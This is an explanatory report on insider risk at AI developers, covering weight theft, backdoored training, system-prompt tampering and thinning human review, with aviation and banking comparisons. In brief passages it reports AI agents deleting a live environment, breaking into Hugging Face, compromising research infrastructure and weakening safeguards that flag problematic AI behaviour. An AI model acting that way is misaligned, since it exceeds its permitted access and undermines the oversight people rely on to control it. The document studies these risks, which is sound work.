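# Insider risk at AI developers when fewer people can check each other, and what aviation's experience shows

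## What is insider risk at an AI developer, and what does a colleague's check do?

An insider is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems who misuses it, on purpose or under pressure from someone else. Insider risk is the harm an organisation can expect from giving people such access. Banks and armed forces have long dealt with it. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face it too, because some of their employees may be able to copy a model, alter it during training or switch off its safeguards.

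Much of the protection against insiders is informal. Colleagues see each other's work and ask what a strange command was for. As AI developers hand more of that work to AI systems, fewer colleagues may be able to ask. Aviation has a long record with an extreme version of this situation, in which one pilot is alone behind a locked cockpit door.

### Trust, access and model weights

In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". Paul Martin once ran the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer is a security researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They say an organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, such as data or intellectual property, and an insider exploits that access or intends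 to. They define a security risk as the harm that is likely to arise if nobody takes further action, so an organisation takes on insider risk whenever it trusts people, and could eliminate that risk only by giving nobody access.

Martin and Mercer describe known cases by five main variables: how deliberate the act was, how far an outsider steered or coerced the person, how well the person hid it, whether the inclination to act came before or after joining, and how much access the person held. Most known insiders turned after they joined, which limits what vetting at hiring can achieve. They also tend to collect access beyond what their role gave them. Some of this is unplanned and happens when an employee changes jobs inside the company and nobody cancels the old permissions, which security specialists call privilege creep. Insiders recruited and directed by a hostile state or a criminal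 group have the greatest potential for harm.

The evidence behind all this is thinner than one might like. Martin and Mercer call personnel security immature compared with cyber security, and they point out that the best insiders may never come to light, so organisations tend to underestimate the problem. (Most of their article concerns AI systems as insiders. They get there by replacing "person" with "entity" in the definition.)

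The most valuable thing an employee of an AI developer can access is probably the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are very expensive to produce, but they are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Privileged access means permission to read or change weights, training runs, safety settings or the logs that record such actions. Access to the logs matters because someone who can edit them can hide what they did.

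In a 2024 description of the security of its live services, Google uses "privileged access" in a similar way, to mean the elevated access that staff receive to administer critical services when automation does not cover the situation. It calls access "unilateral" if someone can use it without approval from another authorised person. An engineer may hold privileged access for years and do no harm, but the concern is access that is both privileged and unilateral.

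### Four ways a person working alone can fail

A person alone at the controls of something important can make an error, become incapacitated, act under coercion or act from malice. Error is the most ordinary. In the chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask readers how many of the commands they type by hand during an outage are one typo away from making it worse. An incapacitated person can no longer do the job safely because of illness, sleep or mental disturbance. A coerced employee acts under blackmail or threats. The motive for malice is usually personal gain or a grievance.

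The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) classifies insider threats differently. Its *Defining Insider Threats* includes negligence and accidents alongside intentional harm, and treats collusion with outside criminals as a subset of malicious threats. It has no category for an employee who falls ill or breaks down. The omission makes sense for most office work, which isn't dangerous when left unattended. It makes less sense for someone in charge of a process that keeps running, such as a pilot or perhaps an engineer watching a large training run overnight. Mental disturbance is also hard to classify as either incapacitation or malice, but a colleague who sees a disturbed person about to do something terrible doesn't need to decide which it is before stepping in.

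The four are worth separating because they respond to different remedies. An "are you sure?" prompt catches errors but does not stop someone acting maliciously. Saltzer and Schroeder, in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, wrote that mechanisms for preventing mistakes offer little protection if a user can deliberately bypass them. The threat of dismissal may deter a thief, but it does not stop anyone from falling asleep, and it has little effect on someone whose family is being threatened.

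A second person can help with all four, which is unusual among safeguards. Similarly, Google says the check it runs on software before deployment limits what one employee can do alone, whether that employee is malicious, has had an account hijacked or was given access by mistake.

### What the second person does

Cross-checking means one person sees another's actions closely enough to notice an error or a wrong act. The checker can then block the act by withholding approval, take over, or report it later.

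The power to block a request is useful only if the approver understands the request and feels free to refuse it. Barrett and colleagues warn about engineers who are uncomfortable turning down a manager, or a colleague standing over their desk, and they consider an approval system of little value if nobody can say no. They also prefer approval of one narrow, precisely described command to approval of broad access, because someone who approves broad access cannot know how it will be used.

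Colleagues need no formal power to notice abuse. Google typically has each team review its own members' use of emergency access, because teammates have the context to spot even well-hidden abuse, such as a coworker repeatedly using emergency access to reach something the job does not require. A central security team sees more of the company but knows less about what any one engineer should be doing.

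A second person can take over only if they have the skill and the access, and can get in. They can report a colleague much later. Martin and Mercer include confidential reporting channels among the measures that protect an organisation once it has granted access. In *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) calls whistleblowers the main source of information on insider fraud. People may also never attempt harm if they expect a colleague to notice and report them.

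In December 2025, a change to a live system at Amazon's cloud business went ahead without the second person's approval it would normally have needed. Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, was interrupted. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes without intervention, that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

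Amazon disputes the framing. The company blames a misconfigured role, which gave the engineer broader permissions than expected, and says that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Whoever is right about the AI, Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that nobody else's approval had reliably stood between one engineer and the live system. (As The Stack noted, Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer.)

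Without a second person, nobody else can block the engineer's action. Software can still request confirmation, and Amazon says that Kiro does so by default, but the request goes to the engineer using the tool, so it guards against little more than slips. Others can still notice a problem, but less reliably. Monitoring systems and customers can detect an outage once it has begun, although Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the December interruption. If the engineer had quietly copied a file instead, nothing would have broken and nobody would have had a reason to look.

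Another employee can still take over if they have the same access and are on call, which a big cloud company can arrange more easily than a team of three. Reporting probably survives best, through logs, if the engineer can't edit them and someone reads them. These remaining checks all work after the fact. That is usually good enough for a mistake on a cost-tracking service, because engineers can rebuild it.

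### The two-person rule, separation of duties and least privilege

Organisations have turned these functions into formal rules. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for a sensitive action, or to approve it. Its best-known form comes from nuclear weapons. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, the United States introduced it in the late 1950s, which reduced the risk that a single deranged officer would detonate a weapon. So the rule addressed, among other things, the kind of breakdown that CISA's categories leave out. Fred Iklé, who studied the problem at the RAND Corporation, recalled that until 1957 American weapons had no safety locks, and one airman might have had access to a weapon alone. Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* reposts his recollection. In some nuclear command systems, two officers must now turn their keys at the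 same time, at consoles too far apart for one person to reach both.

Requiring two people to approve an action helps only if the second person exercises some judgement. Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, recounts how the captain of a Soviet submarine in October 1962 mistook practice depth charges for a real attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Anderson also describes how, in 2007, the US Air Force flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. Handlers, ground crew, a control centre and the navigator all had a chance to catch the error, but each skipped the check or did it carelessly. Anderson attributes this to people relying on others and slacking off.

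Separation of duties divides the steps of a single transaction among different people. Anderson traces it to medieval firms that outgrew the owner's family and had to hire managers from outside. Double-entry bookkeeping helped owners control those managers by recording each transaction in two books kept by different clerks, so that most frauds needed two people to collude. In a modern company a manager decides on a purchase, a clerk places the order, the storekeeper records the delivery and the accounts department pays. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004) calls for US banks to arrange duties so that "no one person dominates any transaction". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* adds rotation of duties and compulsory time away from the job, which let a stand-in see what the usual employee has been doing.

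Anderson's rule of thumb is that if a bank would discover a fraud late and struggle to recover the money, as with a forged loan guarantee, it should concentrate on prevention, perhaps by requiring two approvals. If prevention is hard, as with cashiers who handle cash all day, the bank can count the money every evening. Stealing model weights looks much more like forging a guarantee. The original files stay in place, so the developer may not discover the theft for a long time, and nobody can reliably take back a copy.

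Least privilege means that every person and program has only the access that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles and gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example. Google also limits how long access lasts. An engineer requests membership of a powerful role when the need arises, a colleague approves, and the membership typically lapses in less than a day. This limits how much harm anyone can do alone, but it also leaves fewer people with the access to step in and take over. Google makes an exception to its approval rule when the normal controls lock its staff out. They can then use emergency keys, which Google stores offline, and the system logs the whole session.

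Google says that human review of software before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine-learning code, and that it compensates with other controls. This gap in review matters more for AI developers because such development is a large part of their work.

### Why compare AI developers with aviation

Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk weak. Aviation has better records. Investigators publish detailed accounts of what happened in the cockpit, as they did for Germanwings flight 9525, whose co-pilot locked the captain out in 2015 and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Researchers have measured how often pilots become incapacitated. Regulators have also changed their position more than once on whether a second person must be in the cockpit when one pilot steps out, so the arguments for and against an actual rule on leaving one operator alone are on record.

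In *Security Engineering*, Anderson judges that the $100 million spent on reinforcing cockpit doors removed most of the risk from attackers on board, while the billions spent on screening passengers achieved much less. But a reinforced door can also keep out a captain who needs to get back in. Google's emergency keys exist to solve the same kind of lockout.

Insider risk at an AI developer differs from aviation's in some obvious ways. A pilot who wants to destroy a plane needs only minutes, whereas an insider at an AI developer can spend months collecting permissions, or make a small change to a training run and wait. A crash is public almost at once, but copying a model leaves the original running as before, so the theft may go unnoticed. A pilot who crashes on purpose does not expect to face an inquiry and so is not deterred by one, while someone who steals data usually hopes to enjoy the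 proceeds. The two pilots also sit side by side and watch the same instruments, whereas an approver at an AI developer may know the requester only as a name on a ticket.

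## Are AI developers reducing the human checks on access?

AI developers have handed a great deal of work to AI systems in 2026, but it is harder to tell whether people check each other less as a result. That depends on how many employees hold privileged access and how many of their actions a second person checks, and developers publish little about either. The indirect evidence suggests that each action probably gets less human attention than before at Anthropic and OpenAI, even though both have hired heavily.

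### How much work has moved to AI systems

The most quoted figures are about code. In its June 2026 paper *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into Anthropic's production codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. The Decoder distinguishes this figure from a looser estimate by Anthropic's leadership, which puts Claude's share above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included.

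By autumn, the published share of Anthropic's code written by Claude had passed 90%. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) described the figure as a share of code contributions, so part of the rise since May may come from a broader count. Infobae also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* had given a multiple of eight for the second quarter. Output may have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, but it seems at least as likely that the two numbers measure somewhat different things.

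Code volume is a poor guide to useful output. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that AI lets people easily generate lots of code of very low value. Its author guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees, who were more optimistic. The median respondent estimated about four times the output.

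According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though it had no controlled experiment to rely on. According to Globaia's summary, METR also concluded that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

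So Anthropic may have 45 times the code and about twice the progress. The amount of code matters more for cross-checking, because a reviewer has to read a worthless change as carefully as a valuable one. Either could hide a harmful line.

Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic weighted tasks by the human working time they take and relied partly on ratings that Claude generated. According to The Rundown AI, leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. A person was still supervising the work in that 26%, at least nominally, and Claude presumably helped with much of the rest.

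OpenAI instead measures how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running code and using other software) finish a job without anyone stepping in. It published its latest estimates in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents succeeded unaided 46% of the time on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These estimates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. The increase could be due to better models, to researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate, or to both.

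OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), gives more detail on method. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It updated this method for the November comparison. In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is a fair amount of human contact with the work, but it is mostly between one researcher and that researcher's own agents.

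The averages also cover kinds of work with very different success rates. EconoTimes reports an unaided success rate of 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and 79% for monitoring training runs for problems. The monitoring figure matters for insider risk because monitoring is a form of checking. If agents do most of it, fewer colleagues are likely to notice when someone tampers with a run overnight.

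In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as building AI that builds better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

### Growing companies can still have fewer checks

None of these figures measures human checks. Three others come closer, but people often confuse them with one another: a developer's total headcount, the number of people with privileged access, and the share of actions that a second human looks at.

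A hypothetical developer has 5,000 employees, 50 of whom can read the model weights. If it hires 1,000 salespeople, its headcount rises by a fifth, but the weights are as exposed as before. If it then gives every engineer ten AI agents, headcount and the list of 50 stay the same, but the engineers' colleagues have many more actions to check and no more time to check them. If the security team later cuts the list from 50 to 20, fewer people could steal the weights, but fewer would also be in a position to notice a theft.

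Headcount is the easiest of the three to find. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee* reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic had about 5,000 employees and OpenAI was planning to roughly double its staff. That post was written for sales teams, so its figures are best treated as approximate. Still, growth from 300 to anything near 5,000 rules out the simplest version of the worry, that AI has already sharply reduced Anthropic's staff.

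Other developers have also cut staff. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had laid off about 500 people who labelled training data, and Axios reported in October that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs from its AI division. Data labellers probably cannot reach model weights, so xAI's layoffs may have had little effect on who could steal a model. Meta's cuts included researchers and infrastructure staff, who seem more likely to have had access useful for stealing one.

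Researchers at OpenAI seem willing to work with fewer colleagues to keep their coding agents. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many teams would choose the agents over some of their colleagues if they couldn't afford both.

Meanwhile, the workweeks OpenAI spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI linked the increase to new hires, staff moving from other areas and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. More safety researchers may mean better tests of models, but they won't necessarily check what their colleagues do with the weights.

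### Who reviews what AI systems write

In ordinary code review, one engineer writes a change and another reads it before it is merged. At Anthropic, engineers choose the work, review the changes that Claude generates and decide what to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026). Unless a colleague also reads the change, the engineer who requested it may be the only person who sees it. In that case, an insider could add a harmful change alone, even if Anthropic could truthfully say that a human had reviewed every change.

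The same ambiguity affects approval to deploy. Anthropic has described a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The request kept Claude from acting alone, but it would not have stopped the engineer from doing so, and neither would the confirmation prompts in Amazon's Kiro tool. Both safeguards are checks on the AI system, which is reasonable for the risk the companies have in mind.

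How much can a human reviewer actually read? Suppose that in 2024 an engineer wrote an amount of code each day that a colleague could read properly in half an hour. Eight times as much would take the colleague four hours. Engineers who no longer write code themselves might find those four hours. At 45 times the volume, the reading would take 22 and a half hours a day, so the colleague must either skim or leave most of the reading to software. (This assumes that the extra code is as hard to read as the old code. Some of it may be repetitive, and engineers may not bother to review throwaway scripts at all.)

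The number of agents per person also suggests this. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The Rundown AI reports that by October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 such workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents at once. Runtime may overstate how much supervision agents need, because an agent can spend hours waiting for an experiment to finish. But a researcher with four agents running can't follow each one closely, and colleagues know even less about what those agents are doing.

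OpenAI says that its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and that they make the final decision on scaling up, halting or releasing a system. Those are mostly large decisions that many employees would hear about. An insider is more likely to take small steps, such as changing a monitoring script or copying a file. On October 20, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If an agent can do that unprompted, an employee could presumably ask one to do it, unless a second person has to approve such changes.

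AI systems now do some of the reviewing as well. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) describe models becoming part of code review and security monitoring inside AI companies. They want developers to report how much AI-written code goes into production without human review, and how closely people oversee what models do in areas that matter for security. Anthropic's 80% and 90% figures measure only who wrote the code, so they don't show how much of it people reviewed or how closely people oversee the models.

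Informal checking may be declining too. OpenAI says that attendance has fallen in 2026 at the office hours where several teams help researchers with their experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support and ask their agents instead. As far as OpenAI knows, they have not moved to another channel run by humans.

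OpenAI presents this change as removing a bottleneck, and it surely speeds up research. But a colleague who helps fix an experiment also learns that it exists, and may wonder why it needs a particular dataset or permission. The support channel could therefore serve as a check on access, although nobody designed it as a security measure. The change is perhaps the best public evidence that employees at an AI developer see less of each other's work than they did a year ago, although it comes from one company and concerns only troubleshooting.

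### How many people can reach the weights

Developers sometimes tighten access. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. On August 7, it restricted researchers' use of Astra, its most capable model at the time, to higher-security environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the decline, so researchers seem to have moved much of their work to models with fewer restrictions.

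OpenAI was mainly responding to what its agents had done, and its account does not give the number of employees who could reach Astra before or after. No AI developer appears to publish how many people can reach its model weights. Delaney and colleagues ask for approximate counts of employees and contractors at each level of access, with separate figures for those who can query an internal model, those who can train it further and those who can reach the weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. They also ask how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters. They say their recommendations on insider threats go beyond current industry practice.

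A count of the people with access to the weights would still be hard to interpret without knowing how many of them can copy the weights without anyone's approval, which Google calls unilateral access. Fifty employees who each need a colleague's approval may well pose less risk than five who don't.

Outsiders may never see these numbers. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers send them to regulators in a confidential annex, because details of access rules, monitoring and vetting could help a malicious insider. That is a good reason to keep monitoring methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding an approximate headcount. Still, a foreign intelligence service could learn from a very low headcount how few people it needs to approach.

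## What can one insider at an AI developer do, and what have insiders done?

Employees without access to a model's weights, the obvious target, can still do damage. They may be able to leak research methods, rewrite a live model's instructions, tamper with training or use an unreleased model for their own purposes. These harms differ in how fast they happen, how soon anyone would notice and whether the developer can undo them, so a check that stops one may do little to stop another.

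### Five kinds of harm

An insider who has access to a model's weights and a way to get the files out can copy them quickly, though arranging both may take months. The developer can easily miss the theft and can't reverse it. According to RAND, compromised weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and train it further. The main consolation is that a stolen model becomes dated as better ones appear.

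Research methods can get out even faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls them "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some of the most valuable are so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The developer cannot undo such a leak and may never learn that it happened.

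A leaked method is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the recipient needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it. But it can improve every model the recipient trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that obtained a year's worth of improvements would in effect roughly triple its computing power. How long the advantage lasts depends on how soon others make the same discovery, which could be weeks or years.

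Changing a deployed model's instructions is quick and usually easier to spot. Developers give a chatbot a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's words. Someone who can edit it can, within minutes, change how a product with millions of users behaves. If the result is strange, users will notice, and the developer can restore the old text almost as fast, although it can't retract what the chatbot has already told people. A subtle change, such as a slight bias in how the model describes a company, could last much longer.

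Tampering with training takes longer to have an effect, because the altered model may not reach users for months. Crude sabotage makes training runs fail or waste computing power, and colleagues will see that something is wrong even if they blame a bug. Sabotage is more worrying when the run still looks successful. An insider could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, or train the model to be secretly loyal to one person.

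The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years studying planted backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), states that backdoors stay dormant during normal testing. Some detection methods look for statistical oddities in the weights, but they are much less effective on large, complex models. Others work backwards to find the trigger, which takes a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues consider these traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models because the models accept so many possible inputs.

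Removing a backdoor is also an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues found that existing techniques can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain the model is clean. A developer that knows when the tampering began could retrain from an earlier saved version, at great expense. That requires trustworthy records of the training run, which an insider with access to the logs may have altered.

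The fifth harm is the private use of a powerful model, perhaps one that the company has not released or a version with fewer safety restrictions. The insider doesn't take or change anything, and one more job may not stand out at a company where researchers keep several agents running all day. The developer can withdraw the employee's access in seconds, but that won't undo harm the employee has already done with the model, such as breaking into another company's systems.

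Apart from a changed system prompt, these harms therefore call mainly for prevention, as forged loan guarantees do at a bank.

### How RAND ranks insiders among attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (RAND, 2024), sets out the most widely used framework for protecting weights. It identifies 38 attack methods, according to a summary by Irregular, one co-author's security firm. It also sorts attackers into five classes, ranging from roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and $1,000 to a top-priority state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

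Insiders are in the third class, along with criminal syndicates. The typical outside attacker in this class is a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. A disgruntled employee has much less money and expertise but may have excellent access, especially if they are a senior researcher. Nevo and colleagues group the two because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company could therefore spend heavily on the third level and still be vulnerable to employees if most of the money went to protection from hackers.

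The framework matches each class of attacker with a security level intended to stop it. A system at level 3 should probably stop an insider acting on their own. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop because the service can supply money and expertise that the employee lacks. The framework also lists ways to attack through people, including bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a candidate in a job at the company. When the report came out, RAND highlighted some steps developers could take at once, including cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights and running insider-threat programmes.

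The 2026 study extended the framework from weights to research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes of attack, 38 from the earlier report and six new. The new routes, which include former employees and elicitation (drawing information out of someone in conversation), reflect how hard methods are to contain. A developer can keep weights on secured servers and off laptops, but its researchers remember the methods and take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

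Experts rated human and personnel routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the amateur with $1,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the routes open to everybody, such as exposed passwords and risks from former employees, work mainly because defenders make mistakes. Employees may leak information by accident at a conference, which no technical control can fully prevent. So part of the experts' concern was careless disclosure rather than misuse by insiders.

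These ratings come from a study with only 20 participants, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who completed worksheets. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. Four participants had expertise in security engineering and three in attacks using human sources, but only one in AI research. Specialists in human espionage may well rate it as a bigger danger than other people would, and a panel with more AI researchers might have known better which methods are worth stealing.

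The experts gave yes-or-no judgements about whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers combined these into a score from 1 to 5. A high score therefore shows mainly that the experts agreed an attack was possible, not how easy it would be or how often anyone tries it. The researchers compared the scores with similar ones for the defences to find levels that seemed too weak or too strong. They describe the resulting list of attacks as a starting point and did not try to measure how much harm any particular theft would do.

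To protect research methods at level 3, which is meant to stop insiders, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend monitoring for unusual behaviour, spot checks, screening of new employees and temporary privileged access. They don't recommend requiring two people to access the most sensitive methods together until level 4, where they also add compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, both of which banks already use. A developer could meet the additions at level 3 and still let one employee open its most sensitive research documents alone.

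They also recommend dividing research into compartments, so that each employee sees only part of it. At level 4, the compartments should confine even an agent planted by a foreign state to one area. The experts strongly agreed on the need for compartments but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the burden on research.

Compartments also mean that fewer colleagues know enough about someone's work to notice when it looks odd. AI tools can undermine these compartments too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might show employees material they aren't authorised to see.

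### A theft that lasted almost a year

The trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, produced probably the fullest public record of an insider at an AI developer. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. The trade secrets concerned the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models, not the models themselves.

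Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer. Ding later founded a second company in China and became its chief executive. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company. This fits the pattern Martin and Mercer describe, in which most known insiders turn against their employer after they join.

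Google had several checks. It restricted the documents to employees whose work related to them, which included Ding. It logged file transfers, and both software and human analysts looked for suspicious activity. Ding copied the contents into new documents before uploading them, which according to the indictment helped him evade immediate detection. Google seems to have lacked a rule that a second person had to approve moving such material out of the network, since the indictment does not mention one.

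Google noticed only when Ding uploaded more files from China in December 2023. Ding told an investigator the files were meant as evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement dated December 8 saying all copies were gone. That same day, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the US office to make it look as though Ding was there, and later told Google that Ding had asked for this. The indictment doesn't suggest that the colleague knew about the theft.

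A colleague who might have noticed a long absence was therefore helping to hide it, perhaps thinking it was a small favour. A two-person rule could fail in the same way if the second person is a friend who approves requests without question.

Around December 29, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of the second company. Google searched his past network activity only after that, and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. The necessary records had existed all along, but apparently nobody had looked at them closely, even after the December interview. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* correctly credits Google with detecting the theft, but Google detected it long after most of the files had gone.

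In January 2026, a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The jury deliberated for three hours, Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The defence had argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were treating violations of Google's workplace rules as crimes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

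On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions and acquitted him of those charges, because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

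The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

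The sentence was light compared with the maximum of ten years for each theft count, and it may not do much to deter someone who expects to earn a fortune from a start-up. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If someone could take files from Google this way for almost a year, a more careful thief could presumably have continued for longer, though Google may have improved its monitoring since 2023.

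### Changes that bypassed review

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides two examples of unauthorised changes to a system prompt. In February 2025, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said publicly that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing that it would help. The company reversed the change after users pointed it out.

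By that account, the employee meant well but seems to have used bad judgement. A second person could still have stopped the change by asking whether the company wanted its chatbot to protect its owner from criticism. In February, either nobody had to approve such a change or the employee could easily avoid asking for approval.

The second change came in May, when Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. This time xAI said that it had a review process for prompt changes and that the person had bypassed it.

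The company announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The new checks are the most relevant to insiders, since they should stop employees from skipping a review they were already supposed to seek. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check them too, but only after a change has gone live and only if the published text matches what the model receives.

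xAI's statement did not name the person or explain how they avoided review. The explanation matters, because a technical gap has a technical fix, whereas a reviewer who felt unable to refuse a powerful colleague would need a different remedy. In both cases, the people who noticed were users, and they noticed because the changes were clumsy.

Even obvious misbehaviour by a chatbot doesn't show that an insider caused it. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed a faulty update that had been live for about 16 hours. From the outside, the July incident looked much like the one in May. Users can report that a chatbot is misbehaving, but they rely on the company to tell them whether an employee broke the rules.

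The best-known accusation of sabotaged training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024, it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's model. According to rumours, the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

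The next month, ByteDance sued the former intern for eight million yuan, about $1.1 million. In a notice to its staff, it alleged that the intern had been unhappy with how the team allocated resources and had tampered with code to attack its training jobs in June and July. These accusations come from one party to a lawsuit, and a company has reasons to play down the damage in public while seeking compensation in court.

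If the account is right, one intern was able to disrupt colleagues' training runs for weeks. ByteDance probably lacked either a barrier between the intern's permissions and other people's work, or a second person's review of changes to shared code. ByteDance did not explain in its October statement who noticed the disruption or how. Sabotage that wastes resources will eventually attract attention because somebody has to find out why the runs failed, but a hidden backdoor would have given the team no such reason to investigate.

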